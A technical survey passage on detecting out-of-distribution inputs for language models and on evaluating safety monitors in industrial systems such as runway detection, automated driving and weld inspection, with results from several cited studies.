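Like a time-series forecaster, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. An operator can use the prediction error as an anomaly score, as with sensor readings. But the error depends heavily on how predictable the wording is, and a model can handle a text badly even when its wording is predictable.

### Anomalies in documents, names and generated text

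*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which help to determine the label, and background features, which do not. If a model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones receives book reviews, words of praise such as "best" still mean the same, but "book" replaces "movie". This is a background shift, the counterpart of covariate shift in images. Changes of style or subject area are usually background shifts too, and so is a change of language, since a French review is still either positive or negative.

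Arora and colleagues illustrate semantic shift with a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers but has no label for such requests.

Typing, scanning and encoding errors corrupt the text. A scanner may read "rn" as "m", or a program may turn accented letters into other symbols. The right answer usually stays the same after a few such errors, but not after hundreds. People can also alter the wording on purpose to change the model's output without changing what a reader would understand. A monitor may fail to distinguish such a text from an ordinary one.

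In document classification, an anomaly is a whole document. A model that labels tokens, for example to find the names of people and places, can encounter a single name of an unknown kind in an otherwise familiar sentence. *Uncertainty Estimation on Sequential Labeling via Uncertainty Transmission* (2023) therefore tests monitors on texts that contain both known and unknown kinds of entity, and judges each monitor by the entities it detects. *E-NER* (2023) tests typing errors, unseen words and unknown kinds of entity separately. In most of these tests, a separate estimate of uncertainty worked better than the model's confidence in its label.

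In text generation, a monitor can examine both the input and the output. A model may summarize an unfamiliar article well or a familiar one badly.

### Confidence and perplexity under different shifts

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

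If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. It would also be 4 if the model had to choose between four equally likely tokens at every step.

Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with the maximum softmax probability of a classifier. To compute perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on the normal texts. For the classifier, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of similar size, on the same texts and their labels. They tested both scores on 14 pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, two with semantic shift and twelve with background shift. The table shows seven of the pairs, with all results in per cent. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

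| Normal texts | Anomalous texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Classifier's accuracy on anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on 5 topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Encyclopedia entries, 4 classes | 10 other classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Background | 97.9 | 66.2 | 92.0 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
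| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

Confidence detected anomalies better than perplexity on both semantic shifts, but perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background shifts. Two pairs of datasets are little evidence for the semantic result, though a further experiment supports it. Detection by confidence improved when Arora and colleagues moved more news topics from the normal group to the anomalous group.

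Their explanation starts from an ideal classifier. Let $s$ be the semantic features of a text, $b$ the background features and $y$ the label. If the background is independent of the label and of the semantic features, then

$$p(y \mid s, b) = \frac{p(s \mid y)\,p(b)\,p(y)}{p(s)\,p(b)} = p(y \mid s).$$

The background cancels out, so the classifier is equally confident about a film review and a book review with the same words of praise. The log density of the text, $\log p(s) + \log p(b)$, does depend on the background. It can be too sensitive to it, because ordinary variation in the background may hide a new topic. Real classifiers don't follow this ideal exactly. For example, on one background shift, a larger version of RoBERTa came much closer to the language model's result.

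An operator who only wants to reject errors may not need perplexity to flag background shift. The classifier trained on film reviews was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, slightly more than on new film reviews. An alarm was more useful when the data changed from SNLI to RTE, because accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

Both scores did badly on texts written to expose a model's weaknesses. In one test, the phrase "and true is true" appeared five times in a row at the end of a sentence. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, because language models predict repetition easily, which lowers the perplexity. If five more tokens with a probability of 0.9 each follow the three tokens in the example above, the perplexity falls from 4 to 1.8. Spelling errors were also hard to detect, with an AUROC of 43.9% for perplexity and 57.7% for confidence.

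### Out-of-scope requests in CLINC150

A dialogue system assigns each request to an intent, the action the user wants, such as checking a bank balance. Users don't know the full list of intents, so some of their requests fall outside it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test for this situation, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten areas, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 requests that match none of the intents.

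Crowd workers wrote both the in-scope and out-of-scope requests, so the style is similar. For example, "Is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" is in scope, and "how are my sports teams doing" is not. Some of the out-of-scope requests are failed attempts to write a request for one of the 150 intents. To collect others, Larson and colleagues gave the workers topics meant to prompt requests outside those intents, but only about 69% of the resulting requests were out of scope.

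BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the requests, was the best classifier on familiar intents. With a confidence threshold for rejecting requests, it chose the right intent for 96.2% of the in-scope requests but rejected only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With a 151st label added for everything out of scope, it rejected 40.3% of out-of-scope requests after training on 100 out-of-scope examples and 59.2% after training on 250.

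Unrelated text was a poor substitute for these examples. A separate BERT classifier, trained to recognise out-of-scope requests from the 250 examples and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences, had a recall of only 40.4%. Wikipedia sentences are written very differently from requests to an assistant, so the classifier could probably tell most of them apart by style alone.

Larson and colleagues did not report how many of the rejections were correct. They argued that a wrong rejection only makes the user try again, whereas a wrong acceptance leads to an irrelevant response. But wrong rejections might also frustrate users who often have to rephrase their requests.

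Newer models have replaced BERT in many of these tests, but the dataset is still in use. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses it along with collections of banking requests and programming questions.

### Perplexity in summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found perplexity a poor monitor for models that generate text, although high perplexity seems the natural counterpart of low confidence in a classifier. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and gave it texts from elsewhere. For CNN articles, it often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign a high probability to such a stock sentence, so the output can have low perplexity even though it is useless as a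 summary.

Their alternative uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each token. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens in the input, or in the output, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average embeddings of the training texts. An improved version subtracts the distance from a large collection of general web text:

$$S(z) = D_{\text{train}}(z) - D_{\text{web}}(z),$$

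where $z$ is the average embedding of the new text. An article full of rare names may be far from both the BBC articles and general web text, and the subtraction keeps the rare names from dominating its score.

The table gives the AUROCs in per cent. The two news collections are near OOD and the others far OOD.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
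|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Distance, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 99.5 |
| Distance, output | 94.4 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Distance minus web distance, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

Perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more normal than new BBC articles. In translation from English to French, perplexity had an AUROC of 34% to 66% on nine sets of unfamiliar text. The improved distance, computed on the input, had an AUROC of 80% to 97% on eight of those sets.

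The exception was a set of legal texts, where the distance had an AUROC of 39%. These texts shared more of their words with the training data than any other set did. The model also translated them better than the other unfamiliar texts, so a monitor meant to catch bad translations should accept most of them.

Ren and colleagues tested this second goal directly. They had people rate 400 summaries, 100 from each of four collections, from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well a score ranked the summaries by quality. A τ of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

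| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Distance minus web distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, combined by regression | 0.235 | 0.422 |

On familiar articles, the distance was almost useless for predicting quality. Its success on all four collections probably comes largely from separating news from dialogues and Reddit stories, whose summaries were worse on average. Perplexity was more useful on familiar articles but much less so on chat dialogues, where τ was 0.068. A system that receives both familiar and unfamiliar text therefore needs both scores.

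### A better way to combine tokens

Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide an anomaly. Suppose every normal text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an anomalous text has two tokens with embeddings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All four embeddings are different, but both texts average to (0, 0), so comparing the averages cannot distinguish them.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced the plain average with several weighted ones. The monitor learns directions in the embeddings from normal texts and gives more weight to tokens that match them. In the example, a direction that matches (1, 1) would pick out a token that only the normal text has.

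The AP-OOD paper repeated the summarisation tests without training the monitors on unfamiliar texts or general web text. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal articles, the plain distance on the input also accepted 92.2% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 12.9%. Averaged over four unfamiliar collections, AP-OOD accepted 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Engineers who can use web text have less to gain from AP-OOD, since a simple classifier that Ren and colleagues trained to separate BBC articles from web text had already reached an AUROC of 99.7% on CNN and Daily Mail.

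Translation remains difficult. The best version of AP-OOD still accepted 70.4% of unfamiliar texts on average, with an AUROC of 77.4%.

The new translation results also complicate the case against perplexity. On computer texts, Hofmann and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.3% for perplexity, whereas Ren and colleagues had measured 34.3%. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few valid translations but many valid summaries, so high uncertainty is a clearer warning in translation. That may be why perplexity did better in translation than in their summarisation tests, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, which used the same type of network and the same training data. The length of training may have contributed to the gap, since Ren and colleagues trained their model for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Engineers should therefore test perplexity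 on the trained model they will deploy.

### What is unfamiliar to a large language model

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which texts their model had been fine-tuned on. The training data of a large language model is much harder to describe. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this data is often secret, covers so many subjects that unfamiliar test data is hard to find, and differs between training phases. For example, a medical question may be new to a fine-tuned summariser but not to a model trained on thousands of medical articles.

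Some text is still unfamiliar to language models. According to Tamang and colleagues, a model's performance can fall abruptly on text in another language or with highly specialised jargon. They also mention words whose meaning changes, such as a negative word that becomes slang for something good. But researchers can rarely prove that a given text was absent from the training data.

Researchers can better control what a model has seen by training a small one from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors. The researchers then misspell a chosen share of the words, nearly certain that these errors are new to the model. This method is useful for studying how a model reacts to new inputs, but it is little help in identifying which inputs a commercial model has never seen.

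Other papers count inputs as anomalous if they come from a different dataset. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats one set of science questions as normal, other science questions as a small shift, and questions on law or medicine as a large one. The model may well know more about medicine than about the normal questions, so this measures distance from the chosen dataset rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

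The operator of an application can define normal inputs by the application's scope. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), a request is off-topic if it doesn't fit the system prompt, the instructions that the developer gives the model. For example, a bank's assistant can probably write a good poem, but the bank may still want a monitor to reject requests for one.

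The alternative is to define an anomaly by the model's errors, as with the model scope of a classifier. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat next-token prediction as classification, with the whole vocabulary as labels, so they can adapt OOD scores from image classifiers to find false statements. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks from a single answer, without extra training. Such a monitor should reject a wrong interest calculation from the bank's assistant but accept a correct answer about poetry, so the assistant may also need a monitor for its scope.

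### Subject changes and neighbouring topics

When anomalous texts are about a completely different subject from the normal ones, distances between a pretrained model's embeddings detect them well without fine-tuning. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) tested this method on eight pairs of datasets and found nearly perfect detection, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases. Detection was much worse with models they had fine-tuned on the normal texts.

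*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) also reports nearly perfect detection of far OOD texts, for language models of every size tested. On near OOD texts, only the 65-billion-parameter model performed satisfactorily without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning helped significantly. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning teaches a model to separate the normal classes, which may make it more sensitive to small differences in meaning but discard information about the general subject.

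The choice of embeddings also seems to matter more than the choice of score. Xiao (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, found that complex neural detectors did no better than simple methods such as nearest neighbours when both used embeddings from large language models. Good embeddings help more with some anomalies than others. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), spam messages formed compact clusters, while hate speech was scattered among normal texts.

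Some monitors now compare the probabilities that two language models assign to a text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the ratio between the probabilities from a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose an unusual but in-scope request has a perplexity of 90 under the pretrained model and 30 under the fine-tuned one, while an ordinary out-of-scope request has a perplexity of 18 under the pretrained model and 20 under the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's perplexity alone makes the in-scope request look more anomalous. The ratio corrects this because fine-tuning made only the in-scope request easier to predict.

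Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, compared this ratio with a monitor that follows a text through the layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It needs no fine-tuning and works in three steps:

1. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active, and the monitor keeps the ten strongest.
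2. From normal texts, the monitor learns how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next.
3. It scores a new text by how unlikely its combinations are.

These are the AUROCs in per cent for the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

| Normal texts | Unfamiliar texts | Layer monitor | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 91.7 | 99.8 |
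| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| News on one topic | News on three other topics | 88–98 | 73–82 |
| Requests for 5 intents (SNIPS) | Requests for 2 other intents | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | CLINC150, out of scope | 73.9 | 86.6 |

The likelihood ratio was nearly perfect on far OOD texts but did worse than the layer monitor on news. Neither did well on CLINC150. The layer monitor improved to 83.6% on CLINC150 with the 9-billion-parameter model, but it still flagged 48% of in-scope requests when it caught 95% of out-of-scope ones. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse for 150 narrow intents. They also cite the smaller model's average precision of 1.3%, but that figure is probably a mistake, because out-of-scope requests make up about 5% of the whole dataset and even random scores should do better.

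Some of the errors on news came from the labels. When business news was the normal topic, the technology articles the monitor most readily accepted were about company earnings, such as a report on Intel's profits. An operator who wanted only business news might accept them too.

### Language models as monitors

A large language model can also act as the monitor. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) prompts the model with a list of possible intents, a definition of an out-of-scope label and the preceding conversation. The model chooses a label without any training examples. This is easy to set up, but running a large model on every request is expensive.

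*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model only for doubtful requests. A small classifier picks an intent, and a reconstruction score measures how unusual the request's embedding is. If the score is above a threshold, the language model, which has 8 billion parameters, receives the three most likely intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

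The language model's fine-tuning data contained no out-of-scope requests. Each training request appeared in two examples, one with the classifier's suggested intents and the correct answer, and another with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". The second kind teaches the model to reject a request when none of the options fits.

The main test used 6,492 real requests to a deployed dialogue system, hand-labelled with 42 intents. When the language model checked every request, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40.3% to 69.8%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the rejected requests were still in scope.

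Without fine-tuning, the overall F1 score also fell as the language model checked more requests, from 83.1% when it checked only the most doubtful ones to 74.8% when it checked all of them. With fine-tuning, F1 stayed between 85.0% and 85.7% however many requests the language model checked, so the operator could leave most of them to the small classifier.

On public data from an online gaming company, a rival method that makes two passes through a language model had a higher F1 score than Zaera and colleagues' system, 73.9% against 71.0%. The rival caught more of the out-of-scope requests (95.0% against 74.8%) but handled fewer of the in-scope ones correctly (41.1% against 55.7%). About 68% of the test requests were out of scope, which favours a monitor that rejects too many requests. The ranking could easily be reversed at a company where most customers ask about things the system can do.

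## Trials of combined monitors in industrial applications

A benchmark measures how well a monitor separates one group of inputs from another. A trial tests the monitor in a particular system, such as a landing aid or a factory inspection line, by counting the errors it prevents and the good outputs it discards. A monitor can do well in a benchmark and badly in a trial, because some errors are harmless to the system and some false alarms have serious consequences.

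### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for such trials. In the simplest version, each is a share of all the inputs tested:

- Safety gain (SG) is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard (RH) is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
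- Availability cost (AC) is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the output.

If a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 120 of those and 80 that the model got right, the safety gain is 0.12, and the residual hazard and the availability cost are both 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without a monitor, which is 0.20 here.

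The full definitions replace "right" and "wrong" with consequences. Let $R^S$ be a score for how safe the system is after an output, and $R^M$ a score for how well it carries out its task. With $f$ as the model, $m$ as the monitor and $f^*$ as a model that is always right, the measures are averages over the inputs:

$$SG = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big], \quad RH = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big], \quad AC = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].$$

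Engineers can then give dangerous errors more weight. For example, a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is in more danger than one that reads a speed limit of 30 as 20. The safety gain is negative if the monitor's interventions do more harm than the errors they prevent.

### Single images and whole journeys

The choice of score can change the result completely. Guerin and colleagues tested a pedestrian detector in a simulated driving scenario where a person steps out from between parked cars. They added a monitor that stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if the detector's boxes are inconsistent between successive frames. They ran the scenario 53 times with image faults such as smoke, rain and missing pixels.

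They also tested a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A segmentation model proposes landing zones without roads or buildings, and the monitor checks each zone again at a higher image resolution. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

| Trial | What counts | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
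| Braking | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone | Safety of the zone chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

The braking monitor caught about three quarters of the images with detection errors but prevented only half the accidents. The accident figure is rough, because only about eight of the 53 runs ended in a collision without the monitor. The 80% loss of driving time is a clearer result. The monitor wrongly flagged only 6.5% of the images, but a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If the false alarms were independent, the first would occur after about 15 of the 220 frames. With the same monitor, a car that slowed down instead of stopping would probably lose much less driving time.

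The drone's monitor rejected most of the unsafe zones, but the hazard of the final landing fell by only a third. Rejecting a good zone is dangerous when there may not be another, and a count of unsafe zones doesn't measure this danger. Rejections don't reduce availability, because the drone has already aborted its mission.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that simulators suit this kind of trial because testers can replay the same scenario with and without the monitor. With recorded images, testers can usually only count right and wrong outputs.

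### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of the three measures to test monitors for their runway detector, a small YOLOv5 network. They combined three monitors, one for each of their classes of threat:

1. The first checks the aircraft's position and its roll, pitch and yaw against the limits of a normal approach. An aircraft would get these values from satellite positioning and motion sensors. The trial used the values stored with each image.
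2. The second rejects images with extreme values of four image properties, such as brightness and amount of edges.
3. The third is a box abstraction. It compares the logits of each predicted runway with those of correct detections in the training images.

The system rejects an image if any monitor rejects it. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of accepted images on which the detector is wrong.

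| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Position and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Position and box abstraction | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
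| Image properties and box abstraction | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they rejected correct predictions on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

Much of the safety gain comes from rejecting many images. The three monitors reject 41% of the test set and achieve a safety gain of 0.097, but rejecting 41% at random would have given about 0.082. The detector is still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, so a pilot can trust an accepted prediction only slightly more than one made without the monitors.

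Only the box abstraction did clearly better than chance. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the position check, 21% for the image properties and 20% of all images. Another reason to use the position check is that the detector was not designed to work outside the approach limits, so an operator may want to reject those images even if the prediction is right. How much the check reduces availability also depends on how many such images the test contains, and an aircraft on a normal approach would produce few.

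Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary because their combined gain nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. For all three monitors, the separate gains add up to 0.127, and the combined gain is 0.097. If each monitor caught errors independently of the others, the combined gain would be about 0.102. The monitors therefore overlap about as much as independent monitors would, which is a reason to combine them but doesn't show that each is especially likely to catch errors the others miss.

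### Damaged images and the order of the monitors

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. These are some of the results:

| Damage | Hazard without monitor | Image properties, SG | Image properties, AC | Box abstraction, SG | Box abstraction, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
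| Mild fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

Under the strongest Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), the image-property monitor catches every dangerous image because it rejects the whole test set, including the 18.4% of images the detector gets right. Rejecting everything is sensible when the detector is wrong on the other 81.6%. But the monitor also rejects nearly everything under mild noise, when the detector is still right on 68% of images. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because such damage is rare in practice.

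The monitor is much weaker against medium frosted blur, which nearly doubles the detector's error rate. The monitor catches only about 16% of the errors and rejects 22% of the correct predictions.

The box abstraction does worse than chance under strong noise, rejecting about 6% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the right ones. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness to its dependence on the detector, since whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the monitor. Another likely cause is that the detector draws no box on many noisy images, which leaves the monitor nothing to examine.

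This is the main argument for placing the box abstraction last. The image-property monitor doesn't use the detector, so it can remove heavily damaged images before they reach the box abstraction, which cannot evaluate them. This order also saves computing time, because the position and image checks can reject an image before the detector runs.

Changing the order of the monitors would change which one rejects an image first, and therefore what the operator learns. An aircraft outside the approach limits needs a course correction, while a noisy image means another camera is needed. The system would still accept the same images, as long as any monitor can reject an image and the thresholds stay the same.

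The order also affects how useful each monitor appears. After the position check, the image-property monitor adds 0.028 to the safety gain and 0.116 to the availability cost, so the system loses about four correct predictions for each error caught. Adding the box abstraction next raises the two measures by 0.023 and 0.036, a loss of fewer than two correct predictions per error caught. An engineer who had to drop one monitor should therefore consider removing the image-property monitor if the images are undamaged, but that monitor helps most when the camera fails.

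### Hazardous errors in real driving images

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the same measures to real photographs from BDD100K, using a larger YOLOv5 detector. Their monitors use the weather, road type, time of day and image measures such as brightness to predict whether the detector will miss an object. Salvi and colleagues trained the monitors on 6,127 images and tested them on another 2,626.

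Salvi and colleagues' own monitor learns fuzzy rules, each of which links a group of similar conditions to reliable or unreliable detection. People can read the rules and use them to write the operational design domain (ODD). For instance, the rules led the team to exclude clear nights on city streets when visibility is poor.

They counted both misses, which are objects the detector fails to find, and hazardous misses, which are missed objects in the region directly ahead, where the car could hit them.

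| Monitor | Misses: SG | Misses: RH | Misses: AC | Hazardous: SG | Hazardous: RH | Hazardous: AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The decision tree caught ordinary misses about as well as random rejection would. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it rejected 77% of the images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught about 77%. The fuzzy monitor hardly reduced availability, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues attribute its low gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions, but the figures don't support their claim that it increased safety more than the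 other monitors did.

The results are also imprecise. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but for ordinary misses the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. The hazardous misses amount to only about a dozen images.

One missed frame would seldom cause an accident. In the scenario that Salvi and colleagues use, the car's software stops tracking a stopped car ahead after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds, so a monitor could use several frames to confirm an alarm before the car brakes.

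### Monitoring the present, the near past and the near future

Kaakai and Raffi, who also worry more about persistent failures than single ones, designed a scheme that combines three timescales. Suppose a model's output should always lie between 0 and 10:

- Present-time monitoring checks the current value and rejects an output of 11.
- Near-past monitoring checks a window of recent values. It could flag the sequence 3, 8, 3, 8, 3 if the real quantity cannot change that fast.
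- Near-future monitoring follows the trend. After outputs of 4, 6 and 8, it could raise an alarm because the next values would be 10 and 12.

Monitoring at each timescale can cover the model's inputs, internal values or outputs. Kaakai and Raffi tested only present-time monitoring, on the inputs of a model that inspects welds for Renault. Robots weld parts of a car's rear axle, and a person then checks photographs of every weld. Nearly all the welds are good, so the inspector's attention may slip, and Renault wanted a classifier to help.

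The monitor uses fixed rules to reject images that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. LNE, a French organisation for testing and certification, evaluated it independently on 11,000 randomly selected images:

| Image fault | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 |

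The rules missed few faulty images, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false. Some of these false alarms may have been for images with weak faults, because LNE counted an alarm as correct only if the fault was of medium or high strength.

Precision could be much lower on the production line, where faulty images are presumably rarer. For example, if half the test images were too dark, the same rules would have a precision of about 4% on a line where one image in a hundred is too dark.

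LNE's test measured how well the rules recognise bad images, but didn't check whether the classifier was wrong on them, so its results can't be used to calculate safety gain or availability cost. A defective weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph would not trigger the monitor, so the high recall doesn't mean that the monitor catches 90% or more of the defective welds that the classifier would pass.

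In 2025, Confiance.ai, the research programme behind the trial, opened the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a competition on the same inspection task. Its dataset has 22,851 images, 500 of which show defective welds, so a model that passed every weld would be right on 97.8% of them. The scoring therefore penalises a missed defect more than the answer "unknown", which sends the image to the inspector. Models must answer "unknown" for images outside the stated limits, such as a weld rotated by more than 10 degrees.

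In weld inspection, the availability cost is the time of an inspector who already checks every weld. Even if the monitor wrongly sent 31% of the images to the inspector, as the runway monitors would, the system could still save more than half of the inspector's work. An aircraft about to land has no such human fallback unless the pilot can see the runway.

The competition's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* compares a model with and without added mechanisms for uncertainty, robustness, monitoring and drift. Both versions score the same on performance, but the one with the added mechanisms scores higher on those four qualities. The organisers also scored a perfect model and a random one, so the comparison mainly checks that the scoring works. The drift score comes closest to near-past monitoring, but it does not test Kaakai and Raffi's scheme.

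### A change of joint in arc welding

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, ran their trial on time series from welding. Their model predicts a weld's quality from the current and voltage, measured up to 100,000 times a second. They trained it on overlap joints, in which one metal sheet lies on another, and then gave it T-joints, in which the sheets meet at a right angle. The data cover 157,965 welding cycles, 104,531 of them from T-joints.

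The model turns each cycle into a sequence of codes and predicts each code from the ones before it. Its prediction error is the anomaly score, much like perplexity for text. After an alarm, the factory collects new labels and retrains the model. Labeling only after an alarm can save a lot of money, because inspectors have to cut a weld open to label it. Hahn and colleagues report that the score detected the change better than reconstruction error and softmax confidence, and that retraining kept the predictions reliable.

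The test uses a real change of joint, which makes it more convincing than a test with artificial noise. But a factory normally knows when it switches from overlap joints to T-joints. A harder and more useful test would use a change that nobody has noticed, such as a worn welding tip.

Hahn and colleagues also introduced a measure that conflicts with safety gain. With $a_{in}$ and $a_{out}$ as the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, and equal weight on both goals, it is

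$$\text{score} = \frac{1.5\,a_{in} - a_{out}}{1.5\,a_{in}}.$$

A model with 90% accuracy on overlap joints scores 0.63 if it is 50% accurate on T-joints, but only 0.41 if it is 80% accurate on them. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a model that fails on T-joints, although one that works on both would be more useful to the factory.

### Faults that edited images leave out

Adding noise or fog to stored images changes only the images. In the runway trial, the position and attitude data were always correct, so the trial did not test what happens if a positioning sensor fails. Real faults can also develop slowly. Hodge and colleagues mention a sensor mounting that degrades and lets the sensor vibrate more and more. A monitor may miss the early stages of such a fault, and a test with three fixed strengths of damage does not measure how long the monitor would take to react.

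None of the image edits adds new content, such as an unknown type of weld defect or a vehicle on the runway. The image-property monitor would probably miss the vehicle. Dario and colleagues trained the detector only on synthetic images, so they left out the real photographs in their dataset. Their figures therefore don't include errors caused by differences between synthetic images and real photographs.

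Some conditions are missing from both the training and the test data. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or dangerous to collect, which would include images from landings that nearly end in a crash. A low residual hazard on the available images is weak evidence of safety in these missing conditions.

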